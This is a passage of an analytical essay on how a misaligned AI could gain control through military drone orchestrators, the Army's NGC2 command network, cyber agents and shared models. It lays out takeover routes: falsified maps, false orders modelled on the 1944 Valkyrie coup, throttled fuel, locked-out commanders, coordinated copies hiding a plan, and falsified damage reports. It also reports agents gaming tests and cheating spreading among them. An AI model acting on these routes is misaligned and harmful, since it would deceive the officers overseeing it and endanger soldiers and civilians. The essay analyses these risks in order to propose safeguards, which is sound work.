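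Parts of such a system already exist. Army Recognition describes Ultra, an uncrewed ground vehicle from Overland AI that can carry drone launchers. The company tested it with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in missions to breach obstacles, using equipment that included drone launchers. So a machine can already bring the launcher to the launch site, but in one trial people still loaded the weapons. Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials* quotes Overland AI's director of product, who stressed that soldiers handled nearly every phase of that trial, from loading munitions to replanning in the software. The director meant this as praise for equipment that soldiers could use without help from the company's engineers.

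Supply depends on people as well. The Department of War has more than 150,000 ordinary vehicles on its bases, all with human drivers, and most stand idle for 22 or 23 hours a day, according to DIU's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)*. DIU invited companies to propose self-driving replacements by June 2026. Its stated reason is waste, and the plan doesn't cover ammunition lorries at the front. Most of the labour limit would probably disappear through efficiency measures like this one, which would remove drivers' power to refuse even if nobody set out to do so.

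### How far existing swarms are from this

Existing swarms fall far short of the fleet in these examples. Problems with launchers, radios and machines that can't communicate with each other explain more of this gap than limits in AI planning do.

In the Pentagon's first Swarm Forge experiment, on 8 January 2026, a leader drone guided three expendable attack drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. By Auterion's more specific account, the AI chose the routes and timing of an attack that lasted seconds. It did not choose the day, the place or the enemy. A misaligned AI in the leader drone could have hit the wrong tank or nothing,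 and the experiment would then have ended.

Earlier American trials were not much more ambitious. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes a Navy project in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and another in which drones followed choreographed manoeuvres. Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier attempt to buy thousands of highly autonomous drones quickly, missed a key delivery goal.

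Ukraine has far more experience than the United States, and its example also supports the sceptics. It sent more than a million drones to front-line units in 2025, and Defense One describes those units as operating one drone at a time. Drones flown singly by human pilots give an AI almost nothing to direct, however many there are and however much software each carries. Most public detail about orchestrators is American, though, so we can infer little from it about what Russia or China would let such software do.

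A program can assign routes very well without seeking power. If militaries build orchestrators from such programs, and use language models only to fill in the form, persistent tasking could spread widely without giving a misaligned AI much power. Armed forces may want this anyway, because it could be more reliable. Kempkey and colleagues expect war to push states towards hasty deployment, but they say this risk depends partly on whether the gains in speed and capability outweigh the military's preference for reliable, predictable systems.

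People may also need to delegate less than the contest assumes. In the Overland AI trial, some soldiers planned two simultaneous missions in under three minutes, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks for each vehicle. Others gave vehicles new tasks mid-mission when the enemy did something unexpected. If the coastal command could plan its scouts' missions at that speed, about a minute and a half each, four planners on eight-hour shifts could handle the day's 1,200 missions. People could then stay in charge of the plan rather than only approve it. This is a rough estimate, because the trial used ground vehicles and people planning 300 missions in a shift would soon tire. Still, it suggests that better tools for human planners could provide much of the speed that commanders want from an orchestrator.

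Missions also end when a drone runs low on fuel or a two-week order expires, but these limits are weaker than they look because an orchestrator is meant to join short missions into a long one. No single scout in the coastal command flies for more than eight hours, but the AI keeps its authority over all of them across every landing. An officer who is pleased with the first two weeks will probably renew the order just by saying so.

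An AI on a server can't direct drones that it can't reach by radio, so jamming would disrupt a takeover as effectively as it disrupts an attack. But engineers respond to jamming by putting more of the AI on the machines. DIU's guidance warns that the orchestrator may eventually have to run "in a disconnected, edge environment without access to the cloud", which means on computers in or near the vehicles. The AI could then keep operating without the link that people would need to stop it. A copy on one boat would control only that boat and its neighbours, and would have to coordinate with other copies as agreed beforehand. That makes a takeover harder to organise, but also harder to halt once it has begun.

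The fleet is the part changing fastest. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its latest competition. That is enough for 100 coastal commands with 600 drones each. The purchase doesn't include an AI that could direct them all, but it increases the pressure to find one, because a force buying tens of thousands of drones will struggle to train a pilot for each.

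The Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the end of September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon will send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power". A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass a law.

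These plans don't give an AI any authority. A human officer would lead the command, and under the memo the armed services must also create careers in robotics, which should produce more people able to tell when a machine is behaving strangely. But a single headquarters has reason to prefer one way of directing its drones over a dozen. The plans are already linked to the orchestrator program through Max Strasiser, one of the memo's two signatories, who also spoke for the program in the November announcement. If the new command adopted one orchestrator for all its units, an authority that now covers four drones for a few seconds could cover thousands for months, even if the wording of the permission hardly changed.

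For now, incompatibility between different makes of drone limits how many one AI can direct. An orchestrator can command only the machines it can communicate with, and many of them use their makers' own closed systems. The US Army has begun to remove this obstacle. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes an exercise called Operation Jailbreak, in which the Army asked defence companies to hack into one another's autonomous machines so that the machines could exchange data. The Army has good reason to do this, because a scout drone that can't send its findings to a launcher is of little use in a battle. But the incompatibility has also kept any one program from directing the whole fleet, much as the missing second control centre at Malmstrom kept one crew from launching, although nobody designed the incompatibility as a safeguard.

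## What could an AI do with access to the whole command network?

An army's radars, guns, vehicles and supply records have often run on separate programs, so officers have had to combine the information themselves. A *command network* joins these programs and carries orders to the units that use them. An AI with access to the whole network could read what the commander reads, change what the staff see and send messages that units would take for orders. It could do this without a commander putting it in charge of drones or letting it fire.

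### What the network joins

The best-documented example is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes it as four layers. The transport layer is the radios and other links that carry data, and the infrastructure layer is the computers that store and process it. The data layer combines information from systems that used to be separate, and AI tools organise and analyse that information. The application layer is the programs that soldiers open on a tablet.

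Suppose an officer in the coastal command wants to know whether a battery can fire tonight. Without a command network, the officer has to look at a radar display, phone the ammunition depot and check a duty roster. With the network, the officer can see all this information on one screen and send the order to fire from there.

NGC2 is supposed to cover nearly everything a division does. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) lists six functions that will share information through it: command, intelligence, movement, protection, "fires" (artillery and missiles) and "sustainment" (supply and repair). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* counts more than 40 applications, for jobs including drone operations, planning and radio communications. The network also has to manage who may log in, and it constantly receives software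 updates and security patches.

Until June 2026, the defence companies Anduril and Lockheed Martin were testing parallel versions of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) in two divisions. The Army then chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer for both, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. By October, the Army was delivering NGC2 to I Corps, which commands soldiers in the Indo-Pacific. It has requested $4 billion to continue the work in fiscal year 2027. Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the pace depends on funding.

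None of this gives an AI control of the network. But AI agents need wide access because they are useful to a headquarters largely for combining information from many systems, as Agent Network does for targeting. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) reports that military planners now consider such agents mature enough to deploy in command systems, with a human still in the loop.

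### A prototype without a logbook

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, signed an internal memo about the security of the NGC2 prototype. According to the memo, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what users did.

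The prototype also ran programs from outside suppliers that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the whole system as a very high risk, because an enemy could probably get in and stay unnoticed.

Anduril responded that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir, which also worked on the prototype, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but this did not address the findings about the rest of the system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army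 said it had mitigated several of the risks.

Some evidence suggests improvement. By summer 2026, every application had to pass code scans and a risk assessment before it entered the system, according to Axios. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. So the Army could see at least some of what happened on its network. But no independent assessment is public that covers whether each user can now reach only what their job requires, how long the system keeps its logs, or who reads them.

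Chiulli was worried about enemies and careless users, but the flaws in the early prototype would also have been very useful to a misaligned AI. As at Malmstrom, people's access had grown beyond their authority. An AI with an ordinary account for planning repairs could have read every war plan in the system and left no record.

Monitoring like that in the 2026 test might also miss a misaligned AI whose job is to keep 40 programs working together. Such an AI opens files, corrects records and forwards messages all day, so its misconduct could look much like its normal work. By contrast, an application that suddenly starts copying files it has never touched is easy to notice.

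### Reading plans and changing the map

Suppose the AI that fixes faults in the coastal command's network, and can read and change everything on it, is misaligned.

The safest thing the AI could do is read, because reading changes nothing that anybody would notice. It could learn which battalions will be away next month, which officer approves requests most readily and who has the authority to shut it down. It would stay undetected only if people kept no log of what it read, or didn't check the log carefully. But the AI couldn't move troops just by knowing these things, and it would miss anything people didn't put on the network, such as an agreement two officers made over lunch to keep a company of soldiers in barracks.

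Altering the shared map would be more powerful but riskier. The AI could show a loyal battalion as an enemy column, or remove a real column from the map. The soldiers would know where they were, so the deception would last only until somebody spoke to them or flew over them.

A network that joins many systems makes such a lie easier to maintain because it weakens the checks between them. Suppose an officer who doubts the column's position on the map might compare it with fuel records and a scout drone's video, with an independent 30% chance of consulting each. If the AI has falsified only the map, it has a 49% chance (0.7²) of escaping notice. If all three sources pass through a data layer that the AI can edit, it can make them agree, and an officer who checks the other two will become more confident in the lie. Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003 describes something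 similar happening by accident, when several crews became surer of their mistake because their reports matched.

The lie would still be hard to keep up, because video is harder to fake than a symbol on a map and every new report from the field could contradict it. An AI would probably do better to change a few details for an hour than to invent a whole battle.

### Orders, fuel and passwords

An order that arrives from the right account, in the right format and at the usual time looks genuine to its recipients. Howitzer crews in NGC2's early trials already received their orders digitally. Anduril reported that soldiers in Colorado fired 26 live missions this way "in seconds", while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. The crews still loaded and fired the howitzers themselves, but they had less reason to talk to whoever requested the fire.

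A false order also has to escape the notice of the officer whose name it carries. If a launch crew receives a false order in Major X's name to prepare 40 strike drones, a crew member may mention it to Major X at dinner. The AI could intercept a written reply on the network, but not a remark made in person, so it would prefer orders that nobody thinks worth mentioning. Almost any crew would question an order to attack the capital, but probably not an order to test the launchers at dawn.

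Control over supplies takes longer to have an effect, and supplies are harder to fake because changing a fuel record does not put fuel in a tank. Suppose a loyal battalion burns 8,000 litres a day and has 24,000 litres in reserve, enough for three days. If the AI stops all deliveries, the battalion can't move after three days, but its supply officer will complain long before that. If the AI instead cuts deliveries by a tenth, the reserve shrinks by 800 litres a day and lasts 30 days. Such a shortage could pass for ordinary wartime inefficiency, but the plan would work only if depot clerks and lorry drivers went along with it for a month and nobody in the battalion measured the tanks and complained to someone with spare fuel.

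The AI would benefit most from removing other users' permissions at the last moment. It could close the accounts of the commander and the network's administrators so that they couldn't send counter-orders through the system or close the AI's account. If the AI also manages the accounts, withdrawing its access in the usual way would depend on the AI itself.

People who can't log in notice at once, but they may not suspect an attack. At Fort Irwin, the California training centre where the Army tested NGC2 in summer 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of bad connections. In a real war, an officer might mistake a takeover for a bad connection and spend the first half hour waiting for technical support. The officer could then phone units, send a driver with a written order or have somebody cut the power to the servers. Some soldiers at Fort Irwin kept maps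 on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards gave them a second record that no software could change, but they will probably stop keeping it once they trust the tablets.

### A coup by teleprinter

The German plot of 20 July 1944 shows how much people with few troops of their own can do with a command channel. A group of officers planned to kill Hitler with a bomb and take over the state through the Home Army, which trained and supplied replacement troops inside Germany. Most of the soldiers they needed were not in the plot, and the officers did not intend to recruit them.

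The plotters used an official plan called Valkyrie, written to mobilise Home Army units quickly and extended in 1942 to cover unrest inside Germany. One of them, General Friedrich Olbricht, ran the office in charge of the plan. Every Friday, the military district commanders reported to his staff how many Valkyrie troops they had and how ready those troops were (Jander 2019, *Coup by Teleprinter*). Olbricht's normal work therefore gave the plotters an up-to-date list of the forces available for their coup.

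The first order would give units six hours to prepare. The next one, translated in Stauffenberg's *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (1944), began "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead!" It accused party leaders of trying to seize power, declared martial law and put the police, the civil authorities and the armed part of the SS, the Nazi Party's own force, under army commanders. Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben was to sign it as the new supreme commander, although he had no active command. A soldier who believed the message would think he was preventing a coup by obeying it.

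Claus von Stauffenberg, chief of staff to the Home Army's commander, set off the bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia shortly after half past twelve. Hitler survived with light injuries, but Stauffenberg believed he was dead and flew back to Berlin, where a fellow plotter began sending out the coup orders. *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (Heinemann, 2020) dates the first to about two o'clock, while the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* puts the start of Valkyrie at about four.

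The orders worked for a few hours in some places. Shortly after four, the Berlin guard battalion received its alert from the city commandant, who was in the plot. Its commander, Major Otto Ernst Remer, was a fanatical Nazi, but the commandant had expected him to obey as long as he believed the story. Remer's soldiers began to seal off the government quarter. In Paris, the army arrested the main SS and security officials. In Singh's theory of coups, officers try to guess which side will win, but Remer was not yet making that guess because he did not know there were two sides.

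From about five o'clock, German radio contradicted the story by reporting that Hitler had survived. In most of the 17 military districts, staff were still decoding the orders, so commanders received the announcement of Hitler's death together with the news that he was alive, and most of them waited. One of Remer's lieutenants became suspicious and went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Goebbels put Remer on the phone to Hitler, who gave him command of all the army's troops in Berlin. By about seven o'clock, Remer was working to crush the coup he had been helping.

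The plotters also lost control of their own headquarters. They had locked up General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Home Army, after he phoned East Prussia, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to take part. A signals officer, Lieutenant Wolfram Röhrig, began delaying their messages. That evening, staff officers who had known nothing of the plot freed Fromm after a gunfight in the corridors. Stauffenberg and three others were shot around midnight.

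### How long can a false order last?

Jander argues that the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". But the formula worked surprisingly well while people believed the orders. A few officers with teleprinters got a commander who was hostile to their plot to surround his own government's ministries. The coup failed partly because other channels were still open. Taylor writes that it depended on killing Hitler and on cutting his headquarters off from radio, telephone and teleprinter, a job assigned to General Erich Fellgiebel. Hitler survived, and the plotters didn't keep his headquarters cut off for long enough.

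Hitler's survival also makes it hard to say how much the plotters could have achieved through orders alone. Heinemann considers his survival the most important reason for the coup's failure. Jander adds that his death would have freed soldiers from their personal oath to him and brought several undecided generals over to the coup. Better control of the phones might have gained the plotters another hour or another day.

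An AI would have some advantages over the plotters. It could deliver its orders to every headquarters in the same second, without a decoding delay or an officer like Lieutenant Röhrig holding them back. Stauffenberg's men had to send troops to occupy telephone exchanges, whereas an AI that ran the network could block messages itself. It could also imitate a commander's voice, so someone who received an order could reliably check it by phone only by placing the call themselves, to a known number and over a line outside the network.

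Even if an AI delivered orders instantly, units would still need time to prepare and move. If preparation takes six hours, people have those six hours to discover that an order is false, however quickly it arrived. The more units receive an order, the more likely it is that at least one will check it. Suppose each headquarters independently has a one-in-five chance of phoning the supposed sender before it acts. If an AI sends a false order to three headquarters, there is a 51% chance that nobody calls (0.8³). If it sends the order to 17, the chance falls to about 2% (0.8¹⁷). A takeover needs many units to move or stay away, so an AI would find it hard to send few enough false orders to avoid a check.

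A failed attempt also makes the next one harder. On 15 July, five days before the bomb exploded, the plotters sent out alert orders before the planned bombing, but Stauffenberg did not set off the bomb. They barely managed to pass the alert off as an exercise, and Fromm reprimanded Olbricht. On 20 July they therefore didn't dare send the orders early, and lost hours. An AI might get away with more failures, because people are used to faulty software, but a command that received two false mobilisation orders from its network in a week would probably start confirming everything by phone.

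All of this assumes that people carry out the orders. If an order goes to automatic launchers that can fire within two minutes, a ten-minute phone call to verify it would come too late. Access to the command network might give an AI a few hours of uncertain obedience from a mostly human army, but real control over an army of machines.

### Agents whose job is to get in

Military hacking agents are a special case because their job is to gain access. When one succeeds, it can use a computer that it couldn't use before, which is what its commanders want. A drone fleet, by contrast, has the same 200 scouts after a successful patrol as it had before.

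*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes one such program, ECHOTRIBBLE, using documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to possible contractors. The agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and identify and neutralise targets. The work is mainly offensive, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) adds that the software would move from device to device through a foreign network until it found its target. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

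David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets. The Army describes a more cautious approach. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that humans are responsible for all risk and that "we have not turned any agents loose", as quoted by DefenseScoop. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that the command constantly refines its human oversight of AI. ECHOTRIBBLE is also at an early stage, and contractors may never deliver what the documents describe.

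*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* by Dubber and Lazar (2025) gives the fullest argument for taking such agents seriously. A rogue armed vehicle or aircraft soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, so Dubber and Lazar compare it to an industrial accident. Software agents can copy themselves, move and attack without any of these supplies. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent of this kind, but thought the main remaining obstacle was combining existing tools reliably.

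On this argument, software agents would not depend on ground crews, a dependence that is one of the strongest limits on a takeover by drones. But they would still need computers and electricity, and people run the power stations. Breaking into a foreign power company might let an AI cause a blackout, and perhaps many deaths, but it would not give the AI soldiers or a territory to govern. An agent inside an enemy's network also has no authority over its own side's troops. For a takeover, foreign computers would be most useful as places to run copies of the AI, out of reach of the people who could shut it down at home.

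Withdrawing a hacking agent is hard for the same reason. If people try to remove an agent from 50 foreign computers, with an independent 98% chance of success on each, they have about a 36% chance of removing every copy (0.98⁵⁰). They would also need a complete list of those computers, which they would probably get from the agent. Dubber and Lazar warn that some states may want an agent that retaliates on its own if an enemy destroys or cuts off their government. Its makers would have to design it to carry on without orders, so there might be no way to recall it.

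Agents that defend a military's own network could be more useful to a misaligned AI than agents that attack foreign ones. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that Army Cyber Command has set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people whose work includes agents that hunt on the Pentagon's own network. A defender has to look almost everywhere to find an intruder, and it may need to close accounts and isolate machines to stop one quickly. An AI that meant to lock out human commanders would want the same powers. An enemy might also want them, and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* quotes an Army official who worries that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give attackers another way in.

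A military can reduce the danger without giving up such agents. It can separate the job of looking for intruders from the job of closing accounts, and have a person confirm any closure that affects a commander. Some attacks move too fast for a person to confirm each step, so the agent might isolate ordinary machines by itself while people keep control of the commanders' accounts. The Army could also keep the agents' logs on a machine the agents can't reach, so that none of them could erase the record of its actions.

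### What stays outside the network

No single network commands all of America's armed forces. NGC2 is an Army system. By October 2026, soldiers in two divisions had received it, and delivery to I Corps was under way. An AI that controlled all of NGC2 could badly confuse those units, but the other services and the police could still organise against the AI. Public evidence doesn't show how far Russia or China has connected its networks. A small country with one modern network for its whole force might be more exposed than the United States.

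Some of this separation, like the incompatibility between makes of drone, is accidental, and armies are working to remove it. Where officials keep two networks apart on purpose, a hacking agent may still find a way across, since militaries want such agents to be good at that. A physical gap helps more because an AI can't send an order between networks that aren't connected, though it may persuade somebody to carry the order across.

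Nuclear weapons are the most clearly separated from the rest of the command network. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions, and that experts have understood the danger of automated retaliation since the 1980s. If these states keep to that preference, an AI with access to an army's whole network still couldn't launch a nuclear missile. It could try to frighten a president into launching one by sending false reports of an invasion, but the president would have other sources of information. But keeping nuclear command separate does little to prevent a takeover that relies on drones and conventional troops.

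Disobedience can work even when every technical barrier has failed, as Röhrig and the staff officers showed in Berlin. But someone needs both a reason to doubt the order and a chance to act on that doubt. A digital network removes many of the people who used to handle an order on its way, and a crew that gets a new target every few minutes has little time to question each one.

A phone call to confirm each order would restore some of that time, but commanders would resist it. Anduril advertises that its system lets guns fire within seconds of a request, and a two-minute call would cancel that advantage. The coastal command could require the call only for orders it would rarely need to defend a strait, such as moving launchers inland or sending troops into the capital. Its crews would still fire at landing craft as fast as before, but an AI that wanted to use them against their own government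 would have to deceive a person on a phone line it didn't control.

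## When does a small permission become a dangerous one?

A phone call can stop an order that looks unusual, but a permission can also become dangerous through changes that look routine. The coastal commander might test one AI-guided drone carefully, approve it and then buy 999 more. The AI that directs the scouts might start proposing targets because the analyst who used to propose them has left. Or a new engine might let the drones fly too far for the command to call them back. In each case, the wording of the original permission may hardly change.

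### A thousand machines with one fault

Suppose a force has 1,000 machines, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one machine fails each day, whether the machines fail independently or all together. But if they all fail together, most days have no failures, and about once every 1,000 days the whole force fails at once.

| On any given day | Machines fail independently | Machines all fail together |
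|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A *correlated failure* is one in which many systems go wrong together because they share a model, an update or a data source. A fleet with this weakness can have an excellent record. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, their commander would see about 365 failures in a year, learn what causes them and keep spares. If they all fail together, the commander would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures that year (0.999³⁶⁵), and might well buy more of the machines because they seemed reliable.

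Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and they can share a communications network as well as a model. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen of the US Navy's crewless boats drifting off California and stopped a test for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests that April, the network had trouble carrying the data needed to control several vehicles at once, a weakness that a trial with a single boat might not have revealed.

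Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A military has the same problem when its units separately choose the best available model and all end up with the same one.

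### What copies would need to act together

For a takeover, the copies would have to do something useful together, not just fail at the same time. A thousand drones crashing at once would be a disaster for their owner, but it wouldn't give the AI control of anything. The copies would need a shared goal, a signal or common trigger to start, and enough restraint not to give themselves away before then.

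Copies of one model would probably start with similar goals, because they come from the same training. They might not need to signal each other, since a trigger can be anything they all notice, such as a date or the news that a president has died. Waiting without exposing the plan looks harder. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance per day of exposing it, perhaps by acting early. If these slips are independent, the chance that no copy slips for 30 days is about one in ten trillion (0.999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the copies are so alike that either all of them slip or none does, that chance is 97% (0.999³⁰), the same as for a single copy. So the similarity that makes copies fail together would also help them keep a secret. It would help investigators too, because what they learn about one copy probably applies to the rest.

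Copies of a model could also become misaligned together without planning to. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a model may behave well in most situations and become misaligned in a particular one. If many copies share that situation, they may all become misaligned at once, either because something in it affects each of them or because one copy influences the others. Tests for a lasting hidden goal would find nothing, since the copies had none. Anderson notes that one study of ideas spreading between agents found the risk easy to reduce at present.

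The closest real case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

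These agents shared the goal of getting passing scores on tasks that were often impossible. They also coordinated their timing. One agent asked the others to hold while it prepared a step, and another, which had doubted that the attack was allowed, went ahead after reading the word "GO". But some agents ignored requests to pause, some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the theft of private data. They were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and they were pursuing a better score rather than power. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without being told to cooperate, but it doesn't show that these agents could have kept a plan secret for months.

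### How cheating spreads among agents

Two studies from November 2026 examined how AI agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to the test anyway, for example by making it return the wrong answer the test expected.

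When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats cheated anyway.

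Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. In smaller teams, after a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

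Google DeepMind saw a trick spread in a similar way among 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through a shared library and the agents had "solved" the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library. Agents looking there for good technique therefore found fraudulent proofs, which allowed a small minority of cheats to corrupt the group's results.

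The other November study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked at neglect. It compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programming agents, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

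With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two older models and five points or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a model's performance alone, or in one kind of team, was a poor guide to its performance in another kind of team.

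The main explanation for the sepsis result was *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams concentrated on their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

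A military that tests only one copy of a model by itself could badly underestimate how often the model will break rules in a group. Something like the neglect that Srinivasan and colleagues found could also happen with the launch trucks that the coastal command's AI moved inland one at a time. If separate agents handled routes, fuel and camouflage, each could do its job properly while none checked whether the drones could now reach the capital.

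The studies are much weaker evidence about a takeover. A cheating agent in Vaid's experiments got a passing score, which was what its task rewarded, whereas an agent that joined a plot would be giving up its task for something else. In the large networks, the cheating also stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's. Drone software with fixed rules might not be open to this kind of influence at all.

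A military version would more likely involve a shortcut. Suppose the command grades its scout software by how many inlets each drone reports as watched. One copy of the software films only the mouth of an inlet but reports the whole inlet as watched, and the system accepts the report. If the other copies learn from a shared record of accepted missions, all 200 scouts could be doing the same by evening. The command would then have the same blind spot in every inlet, even though no copy was seeking power.

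### One model for the target, the drones and the damage report

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the American armed forces divide the planning of an attack. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places nobody may strike. A weapons specialist matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer explains the likely consequences. Planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Each person has a chance to notice something the others missed.

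Maven now helps with much of this work. Besides suggesting targets, it recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to a Guardian report summarised by The Decoder. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can also read damage assessments after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, praised Maven for letting officers identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out "all from one system", instead of the eight or nine they used to need.

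However, a single system can consist of many components rather than one model. Defense One describes Maven as a collection of components, some older than any large language model, and Claude as an add-on that helped operators use the rest. Components built separately can still contradict one another, and people still have to choose the targets. But separate components help little if they all rely on the same bad data. Defense One attributes the strike on the school in Minab partly to a failure to check one intelligence agency's data against another's.

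Suppose the coastal command goes further and lets a single model propose targets, direct the drones and assess the damage. The model proposes striking a warehouse, which it describes as a workshop for enemy drones. An officer asks for more evidence, so the model sends a scout drone that films lorries at the back gate and misses the families queuing for food at the front. The officer approves the strike. Afterwards, the model picks the images for the damage report and describes burning cooking oil as exploding ammunition.

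If a different model or a human analyst had controlled the scout, the scout might have filmed the front gate. If either had handled the damage report, the officer would probably have learned about the mistake the next day. When one model does all three jobs, only the officer can independently check its false claim about the warehouse, and the officer sees only what the model has selected.

The false damage report also improves the model's record. If the model has proposed 100 targets and ten were false, an independent assessor would put its accuracy at 90%, but the model can report 100%. The commander may use that figure to decide how closely people need to supervise the model. A misaligned AI could use the same arrangement to remove obstacles to a takeover, for example by proposing as a target a mast that carries the officers' phone calls and labelling it an enemy jammer.

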